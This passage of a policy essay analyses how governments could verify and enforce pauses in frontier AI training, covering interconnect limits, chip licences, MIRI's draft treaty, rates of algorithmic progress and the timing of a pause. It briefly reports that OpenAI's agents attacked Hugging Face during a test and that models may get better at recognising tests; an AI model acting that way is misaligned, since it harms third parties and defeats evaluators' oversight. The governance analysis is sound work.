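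Monitoring could also expose trade secrets, and it would give whoever runs it a lot of power. Baker and colleagues would therefore monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

### Proving that training has stopped

Data centres would probably keep operating during a pause in training, because companies would still want to serve customers with their existing models. Inspectors would have to confirm that busy chips were only running those models.

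One approach is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. A large training run uses many copies of a model, which learn from different data and must repeatedly exchange updates to the weights. Copies that answer customers' questions (inference) don't need to communicate with one another. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, training requires roughly 10^11 bytes per second in and out of each group of chips, while inference requires roughly 10^6. A limit between those figures should make training impractical without affecting inference.

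Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this idea in July in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, supervised the work. The test used two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. The machines exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second when a model answered text questions.

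The two researchers propose limiting data transfer between machines to 1 megabyte per second. One of their training runs moved more than 10 terabytes between machines, which takes about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes per second but would take nearly four months under the limit. Their monitor also detected a form of training designed to reduce communication between machines.

Two legitimate activities came close to the limit or exceeded it. Generating one image every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second, so a busier service might need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds the limit, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that inspectors could first check the weights on a server they trust and then let them through.

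The result supports the basic idea, but an experiment on four chips can't show how it would work in a data centre with 100,000. Developers could also easily falsify the results from the tested version, because their own machines run the monitoring software and report them. They could install this version with a few weeks of work, which makes it suitable for companies that want to build trust, but a treaty between rivals would need hardware that the developer can't control.

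Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time producing outputs, as it does when serving customers. This gap is important because OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning during its summer halt but kept its products running. For now, an interconnect limit is a promising way to verify a pause in pretraining, but it has not been shown to work for a pause like OpenAI's.

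Network taps could provide stronger evidence. Inspectors could record a sample of a group of chips' inputs and outputs, then rerun the inputs on another cluster to check whether the declared model gives the same outputs. This could identify which model was running, but it requires reading the traffic, whereas enforcing an interconnect limit only requires measuring its volume.

### Ways to cut off the chips

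Once a regulator has found an illegal run and has the power to stop it, the result depends on who controls the chips. These are Ansari's ratings of the main methods:

| Method | Effect on a run already under way | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension by a cloud provider | Ends the customer's access | Available now |
| Export controls | None on chips already delivered | Available now |
| Location checks | Show that a chip is where it shouldn't be | Near term, using software |
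| Licences that expire | Slow or stop the chips when a licence runs out | Needs research and development |
| Remote shutdown | Stops the chips on command | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Approval by several parties | Prevents a run from starting | Speculative |

The quickest method is for cloud providers to suspend the developer. They already suspend customers for other reasons, and a developer such as Anthropic, which rents chips from several providers, could not continue its run if they all suspended it. This doesn't work against a company that trains on its own chips, and it is harder to enforce against a provider in another country.

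Export controls restrict future supply, so they affect who can start a large run in a year or two. Using a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, Yoon and colleagues found that overly strict controls can encourage the target country to develop its own chips, while lax controls invite smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed by early December, would give American officials a better idea of where exported chips are, but they still wouldn't know what the chips were computing.

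Location checks are relatively simple because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A server sends a chip a coded message to which only that chip can produce the correct reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security features that could support these checks.

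Expiring licences would give a regulator much more control. Each chip would need a signed authorisation that runs out after a set time or amount of computation. In one design from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the 29-day run would take almost eight years. Another design spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, any one of which can stop the chip working. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

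A 30-day licence issued on the first day would cover the entire 29-day run, whereas a weekly licence would let the regulator refuse renewal on days 7, 14, 21 and 28. But chips that serve customers would need licences too, so if licences were short, any mistake or breakdown at the licensing authority could soon interrupt ordinary services.

Existing chips aren't secure enough for this. The H100's protections keep cloud customers from interfering with one another but weren't meant to protect the chip from an owner who can take it apart. Ansari argues that the protections needn't be perfect. Against companies, they only need to make cheating cost more than complying. A state could defeat the locks on a single chip in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors might notice the damage. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be worse, because it could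 affect every chip in a production run.

The political objection is harder to answer. If the United States could switch off chips anywhere in the world, few other countries would want to depend on them. Some designs would therefore require several governments to approve a shutdown. That protects against abuse, but the governments may have only a few weeks to agree before a run on one of the largest clusters finishes. Licences that lapse unless the governments renew them would avoid this problem, since a disagreement would stop the run.

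Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine most of these methods into what they call a Compute Pause Button. They compare it to a tax system. Licences and limits on the chips prevent violations, as withholding tax from wages does, while inspections discover them later, as audits do. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware features aren't ready, and without them the scheme can do little to prevent violations by developers who own their chips.

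### How long new chip features take to spread

A law that required licensing features in every new chip would have little effect at first, because most chips in use would be older. If the total stock of computing power grows g-fold each year, and nobody retires old chips, then the share made since the law took effect is, after t years:

share = 1 − g^(−t)

If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, new chips make up 60% of it after one year and 84% after two. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, they make up 33% after one year, 56% after two and 80% after four.

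In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the features, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. If a government ordered the features in January 2027 and the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the first chips with them would arrive in mid-2028 under the shortest development time and make up 84% of the stock by mid-2030. Under the longest, they wouldn't reach that share until 2033. Pachocki thinks AI could bring about a leap in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

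The share can also give a false sense of security. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters. If the world had 10 million H100s when the law took effect, they would be only 16% of the stock two years later, but still enough for 100 clusters of 100,000. A law on new chips therefore needs a plan for finding the old ones. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that, once the development work is done, manufacturers could add security features to existing chips within one to two years, provided governments already know where the chips are.

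Ordering the features early keeps this option open without committing anyone to use it. Even people who doubt that a pause will ever be necessary have a strong reason to start now, as long as they trust the safeguards against abuse.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would use inspectors inside data centres rather than wait for new chips. The purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

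| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs a report and approval before it starts |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100 equivalents | Must be in a declared and monitored site |

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show a new technical body its code, data and FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during training and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. No regulator in the EU or the United States has this combination of powers today.

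Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and would then update the register every 90 days. The threshold of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cover almost any serious project but exempt nearly all individuals. Under efficient conditions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but some smaller clusters would have to move to monitored sites, where their owners would use them remotely.

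Finding all these clusters would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. Training spread over many small sites would weaken any register based on cluster size, so the draft would limit an unregistered cluster's total memory as well as its speed.

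The ban's threshold is so low that detection during a run would be almost useless against a large data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and the largest site in operation would take less than an hour. Random inspections can't respond that quickly. The treaty would therefore depend on inspectors controlling what the chips do before a run starts. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft explains that a facility would have to shut down if inspectors couldn't verify what its chips were doing, and that the technical body could impose interconnect limits.

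These measures are meant to expose secret violations, and they can't stop a government that openly expels the inspectors and starts training. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, but one prepared to break the treaty could ignore that requirement too. The other members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give more warning, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models.

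The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the figure in most American laws and bills, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody can predict which scale of training will produce a dangerous ability. They also want to stop before such a model exists, because afterwards governments would need more invasive controls on the chips that run it. Their argument about unpredictability is consistent with the evidence that abilities can appear suddenly, but uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the limit should be 10^24 rather than 10^25. The choice also reflects their view that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify very large sacrifices. People who think the risk is much smaller or more distant will find it hard to accept a treaty that bans every new frontier model.

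MIRI acknowledges that the draft treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It argues that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, because a handful of people might end up in charge of a superintelligence. It also accepts that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and suggests smaller steps in the meantime. The United States and China would first track their own chips, then notify each other of major training runs, and then test verification methods together. These steps would also be useful for a much milder agreement.

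The most controversial part of the draft would ban or control research on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but include them because better methods would allow developers to build more capable models without exceeding the FLOP limit.

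## How long a fixed compute limit holds

A simple formula shows how quickly better methods weaken a FLOP limit. If an ability takes C0 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C0 / r^t

Suppose training a model to have a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the compute required falls by a factor of r each year. In three years, it will take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (10^26 ÷ 27) if r is 3, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP (10^26 ÷ 216) if r is 6. A customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years for the original run, but under five months for the first of these smaller runs and 18 days for the second. Both would be far below the 10^26 threshold in most American laws and bills. How long a limit lasts therefore depends mostly on r, and estimates of r range from about 2 to 60.

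### Why the same ability takes less compute

The most familiar reason a fixed compute limit weakens over time is that algorithms improve. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, learns more from each operation than the LSTM, the design it replaced. Reinforcement learning has also helped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run.

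Data may matter more than either. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the older Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while the newer Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts, but nobody tests for that knowledge. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the model designs and open datasets of 2019 with those of about 2025. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the newer one, a trained classifier selected the pages most likely to improve a model. Taken at face value, their result implies that most of the progress came from better data, though they call that reading naive.

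Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can very quickly reduce the compute needed for a given ability. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and distillation requires an existing model. A limit that prevents the first model with a new ability therefore also prevents distilled copies of it, so it should hold for longer than measurements on existing abilities suggest.

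### Estimates of the yearly fall

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, who found that r was about 3 for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates use different methods, and most are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

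ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that shared the same methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so r is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate of k is weak because it comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. With the second generation alone, r would be 4, and with the most recent alone it would be 20. Overall, r ranges from 1 to 50. Measuring the rise in b among the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable models, gives an r of about 9.

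MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on a common index of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median of these lines gives an r of 16, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives about 60. These figures measure catch-up progress, meaning how fast others can reproduce an existing ability, and include gains from distillation. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled but got similar results when they included them, so this choice doesn't explain their lower figure.

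Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead of comparing published models. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. When they extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and data for another 3.7-fold. Together these two changes make up 88% of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. The total was 3,360-fold, which makes r about 2.1.

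| Source | Method | r | Range | What 10^26 FLOP becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated | 2.1 | Sensitive to the extrapolation | 1 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Common scale of ability | 6 | 1 to 50 | 5 × 10^23 |
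| Epoch AI | Author's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 | 2 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^20 |

### Why the highest rates won't last

If r = 60, then three years from now a single server with eight H100s could reproduce today's 10^26 FLOP model in less than two days of training. That is hard to believe, and the way MIRI reached the figure of 60 gives several reasons to doubt that it can be extrapolated over three years.

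Some of the steepest lines come from models that used compute inefficiently. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the index's higher scores. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth of the compute, but the field had not become ten times more efficient in a week. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, over a year. Removing Grok 3 and one other model lowers MIRI's weighted average from 57 (which MIRI rounds to 60) to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

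The method also selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each score, which will often be one whose compute has been underestimated. Developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Older models look worse than they should because the index includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers were training for two years earlier. A critic who raised some of these points in a comment on MIRI's post still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year. Both sides therefore put r for catching up above 3, and they disagree about whether it is nearer 10 or 60.

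Some of the gains can happen only once. After a developer switches from unfiltered web pages to carefully chosen data, or from ordinary models to reasoning models, the next improvement has to come from other changes.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest a further reason, which matters more for a compute limit. The formula uses the same r at every scale, but if the biggest improvements help mainly in large runs, r is lower for developers with little compute. At about 10^16 FLOP, they estimate, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. The compute needed for an ability might therefore fall quickly from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^24, then much more slowly to 10^22. A limit would also reduce r, because developers could no longer run the large experiments that show which ideas work at scale.

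This would be good news for supporters of compute limits, but the evidence is thin. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI, reviewing an earlier version, called it heroic to extrapolate the results over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. A regulator would be unwise to count on r falling below 3.

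### Who gains from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of this progress. The access effect is that more people can afford an ability that already exists. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys more ability, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities first and stay ahead while the old ones spread.

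Cheaper chips strengthen both effects. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. With r = 3, the FLOP needed for a given ability fall 27-fold in three years, but the cost of that computation falls about 76-fold. A FLOP threshold doesn't adjust for chip prices, so the number of people who can afford a run just below it keeps growing.

A fixed limit on every developer would weaken the performance effect without ending it. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models have gained 0.55 units of ability a year, and that better methods would still deliver about 0.3 a year if training compute stopped growing. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, which takes developers about two years to cover at the first rate and would take three and a half at the second. The limit would slow the leaders by nearly half, but they would still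 reach new abilities without breaking it. It would also stop them from outspending their rivals, so followers could catch up more easily.

For dangerous abilities, the important quantity is the time between the two effects. When a developer first finds that a model can help with cyberattacks, few others can train such a model for a while. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require testing and information-sharing from the largest developers, so that society can use this time to build defences. Defenders can use a better model to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. In biology the head start may help much less, because a model good at protein design can't necessarily find a cure for something a weaker model helped to make.

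### The open-weight lag as a check

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long the head start lasts. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag varies by capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers can't train for. The true lag may therefore be closer to eight months than four.

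The lag gives a test of the formula. If two developers have equally good methods but one has only 1/m of the other's compute, it will be behind by:

lag in years = ln(m) ÷ ln(r)

With r = 6, a developer with half the leader's compute would be about four and a half months behind, close to what Epoch AI measured. A developer with a tenth of the compute would be 15 months behind. For that lag to be only four months, r would have to be 1,000, far above any credible estimate. If the makers of open-weight models do train with a tenth of the leader's compute, they must be getting help that the formula leaves out, such as distillation from the leaders' models.

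At r = 6, the formula implies that somebody with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs more than two and a half years to catch up by training their own model. If another company publishes comparable weights after four months, that person no longer needs to train one. A compute limit can preserve the longer delay only if it also constrains the companies that publish weights.

### Spending compute on answers instead of training

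A training limit doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions, so a model below the limit can close some of the gap with models above it by computing for longer, as Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. But on mathematics benchmarks, each further gain of a few points usually requires a model to multiply the length of its reasoning, so the compute needed soon becomes very large.

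MIRI's post compares two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, yet outperformed it when allowed to reason before answering. Without that reasoning stage, the two base models performed very similarly. The newer model was also more expensive to use, despite being smaller, because it wrote much more for each answer, which offset part of the apparent saving in training.

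How much this weakens a limit depends on what people want the model to do. MIRI's author thinks inference costs matter little for catastrophic misuse, and cites a paper in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Many criminals could afford even a hundred times that price. The critic replied that today's models are still far from catastrophic abilities, and that running costs do matter on the hardest tasks they can usefully do. Both points seem right. A training limit gives little protection where one good answer, such as a single exploit, is enough to do harm. It gives more where the harm requires thousands of copies working for months, because whoever runs them needs a large cluster that a regulator might find.

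Companies already move compute between pretraining, post-training and inference. Transformer describes a three-way trade-off among them, and a limit on pretraining would push more money into the other two.

### Lowering the limit and counting more compute

The simplest response is to lower the limit as methods improve. To keep matching the same level of ability, the limit would have to be divided by r each year. If r is 6, it would fall from 10^26 to about 5 × 10^23 after three years. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms but sets no schedule for doing so. A legislature could also set a lower limit from the start. The tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggested would last about two years if r is 3 and 15 months if r is 6.

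Nobody knows r well enough to write a reliable schedule. If a law assumes r is 3 and it is actually 10, the limit will be 37 times too high after three years. The opposite error would make the law cover runs that pose no new danger. Enforcement also becomes harder as the limit falls. By Shavit's figures for a world with 10 million H100s, finding a run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP takes 400 times as many inspections as finding one slightly above 10^26 FLOP. The falling limit would also cover universities and small companies, which can't afford compliance staff.

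Hooker's proposed threshold, which moves with each year's models, would probably rise over time. A rising threshold suits the performance effect because it keeps attention on the few developers likely to discover new abilities. A falling threshold suits the access effect because it still covers a known dangerous ability as developers need less compute to reach it. A government worried about both effects would need a rising threshold for testing new models and a falling one for abilities that tests have already shown to be dangerous.

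Another response is to count compute that the limit now misses. SB 53 already adds later fine-tuning to the total. Until recently this would have changed little, if MIRI's author is right that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models in his data. It matters more for models such as Grok 4, which used a lot of compute in post-training. A law could also count the compute used to produce synthetic data or to train a distilled model's teacher. DistilBERT's total would then rise from 3% of BERT's compute to 103%. However, a developer that trains on another company's outputs usually doesn't know how much compute went into that company's model. Counting more compute also doesn't address better algorithms or better-chosen data, which reduce the total under any counting method.

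### Restricting the research itself

The remaining option is to slow r directly by restricting research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that other countries were obeying the restrictions, and lists 28 possible measures. He leaves open which research the restrictions should cover.

The checks on banned research that governments could use soonest, like those on training runs, rely on people such as whistleblowers, interviewers and intelligence officers. An American scheme that rewards people who report financial crimes has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Companies could have several employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research was under way, though this would not stop a determined cheat. For companies that declare their work, Scher favours software that reads their code and reports only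 suspected violations, to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that the software received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

He also proposes reviewing large training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need a big cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors could detect the algorithm there. Most checks on how chips are used still need considerable development.

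Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to learn which are worth using. A limit on large runs would by itself make that harder. Governments that enforced the limit well might get much of the benefit of a research ban without policing laboratories, but they would not stop improvements that need no large test.

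Scher expects that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it also depends on governments wanting to enforce the ban. A government running a secret project would not prosecute its own researchers.

A broad research ban would severely restrict freedom of inquiry. Scher's list of measures includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secured workplaces without personal devices, and official review of papers before publication. He warns that governments could use such powers for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. Computer scientists often work in public, and a discovery that makes a dangerous model cheaper may do the same for a medical model or reduce the electricity a data centre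 uses. Officials would have to judge what an idea might lead to before anyone had tested it. In the United States, review before publication would also face a strong First Amendment challenge. The case for a broad ban therefore depends on believing that the danger is catastrophic and that milder measures would fail. Whistleblower protection and better record-keeping carry much less risk of abuse, and governments could adopt them without a ban.

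A research ban would be easier to enforce while AI research still depends on people. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to know who most of them are. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

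## Stopping early or stopping late

The best time to enforce a research ban is also when governments have the least evidence that they need one. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem, later named the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change or stop it cheaply, but they can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that control has become slow and expensive.

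With frontier models, the dilemma unfolds over months rather than decades. Stopping before a training run only leaves some chips idle, but nobody can say which abilities the run would have produced. After the run, testers can examine the model, but a stop has to cover every copy of the weights and overcome resistance from the company that has just paid for them.

### What a late stop has to achieve

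A small example shows how much depends on whether a late stop works. Its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a government must either forbid a certain model forever or let the developer train it, test it and stop it if it proves dangerous. The model is dangerous with probability p. If it is safe, it brings a benefit B. If it is dangerous, the late stop works with probability q, and nobody gains or loses anything. If the stop fails, the model does harm H. Never training the model is worth zero, so training first is better on average only if:

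(1 − p) × B > p × (1 − q) × H

If p is 5%, B is 1 and H is 100, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 5 × (1 − q), so training first is better only if q exceeds 0.81. For a late stop to work, the tests must find the danger, and the order must then reach every copy that matters. If each of these steps succeeds 90% of the time, q is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the government only breaks even.

The required q changes a great deal with the other numbers:

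| Chance that the model is dangerous | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any q | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

Two officials who agree that H is 100 will therefore disagree completely about timing if one puts p at 1% and the other at 5%, even if they agree about the regulator. How late a government can safely act depends on reversibility. A biased hiring tool has a small H and a high q, while a model that can help somebody make a pathogen has a large H and a low q.

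The example leaves out the option of training later, which most real proposals involve. Suppose q is 0.75 today. Training first is then worth 0.95 − 1.25 = −0.30, so a permanent ban looks better. If a year of work on security and monitoring would raise q to 0.85, training after that year is worth 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. Waiting is then the best of the three options, as long as the delay loses less than a fifth of the benefit.

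It also leaves out rivals. Never training a model has a value of zero only if nobody else trains it. If a competitor with weaker safeguards will train it anyway, holding back doesn't remove the harm. That alone is not a reason to go first, since the competitor may still train its model. Going first helps only if the leader uses its head start to build defences or persuade the competitor to stop.

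Finally, q can change as models change. If Pachocki is right that models will get better at recognising tests, a regulator who estimated q from last year's models will be too confident.

### The case for waiting

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most developed argument for a late pause. It separates the time before a very capable system is completed from the time between completion and deployment. Before completion, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on the stronger one. Afterwards they can run the real system under restrictions, look for the ways it fails and use its abilities in their own research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because on these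 estimates a month's delay just after completion would improve safety more than a month's delay before it.

Amodei has also stressed how much researchers can learn from real systems. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. But this supports an early pause at least as well as a late one. If today's models offer that much to study, researchers can make use of an extra year even without a stronger model.

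Waiting also lets the developer base its decision on evidence. In one version of Bostrom's model, the developer doesn't know how risky its system is and tests it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 95% risk of catastrophe fails 95% of its tests, so the developer soon learns to hold it back. These tests are much worse at telling moderate risks apart. Ignoring any safety progress between tests, a system with a 10% risk passes three in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 51% of the time. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

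Political support may also grow. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people will no longer need to extrapolate to see the danger. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people could decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. The events of 2026 partly support Ord's view. The Indian Express reports that the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its own successors hardened Amodei's position, but the attack did not persuade Trump to support a slowdown. Relying on visible danger also means hoping for an accident that is bad enough to change minds but mild enough to recover from.

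People also lose benefits while they wait. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He assumes an average of 40 remaining years of life without it and 1,400 with it. On those figures, launching immediately raises life expectancy even with an almost 97% risk of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. That result depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption, and it compares launching now only with never launching.

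### How long Bostrom would wait

When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/s) × ln[p0 × (m0 + s) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

Here p0 is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), and m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a wait of 3.2 years, by which time the risk is about 10%. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the wait is about 15 months, because the safety work is soon done. If it falls by only 1% a year, there is no wait at all, because waiting would add very little safety while people kept dying.

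How long to wait depends on whose interests count, even for people who accept all of Bostrom's facts about AI. Bostrom considers only people alive today, for whom each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of death, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. An earlier model by Binder, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity as a whole. According to Bostrom's summary, waiting is worthwhile in that model as long as safety work reduces the danger of AI faster than the other threats accumulate. If those threats amounted to 0.1% a year, a figure used here only for illustration, the same 20% risk, falling by a fifth each year, would justify waiting about 17 years instead of three.

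A more practical difficulty is that Bostrom's pause begins after the weights exist. His main model counts the danger from AI only at launch, so it leaves out the chance that someone steals the system during the pause or that the system does harm from inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. In the earlier example, a late pause is attractive only if q is already high, and security work before training is one of the few ways to raise it.

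The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's paper outright. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is only partly fair. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best policy does speed up development before completion, but Bostrom also says his analysis implies no particular policy by itself.

### Overhang

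Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One of the most discussed is overhang, the chips and methods that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose governments ban frontier training for two years while the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. A company that could use 100,000 H100s at the start could use 625,000 at the end. In 29 days it could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26. If researchers also kept finding methods that cut the compute needed to a third each year, the company's first new run would be equivalent to one with 56 times the compute. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level through several generations of models, each giving testers and the public some experience of what was coming.

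If the ban also covered research, and weaker demand slowed the growth of the chip stock to 1.5-fold a year, the jump would be only 2.25-fold. The scope of a pause can therefore matter more than its length. A limit on large training runs alone is the easiest kind to enforce but leaves the largest overhang.

This could make a pause harmful or only less useful, and *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post on LessWrong, says that people often confuse the two claims. In the example, even the full 56-fold jump only brings the company to where it would have been without a pause, on about the same date, so nobody gets a dangerous model sooner. The pause would do net harm only if the damage from the jump's suddenness outweighed what people gained from two quieter years.

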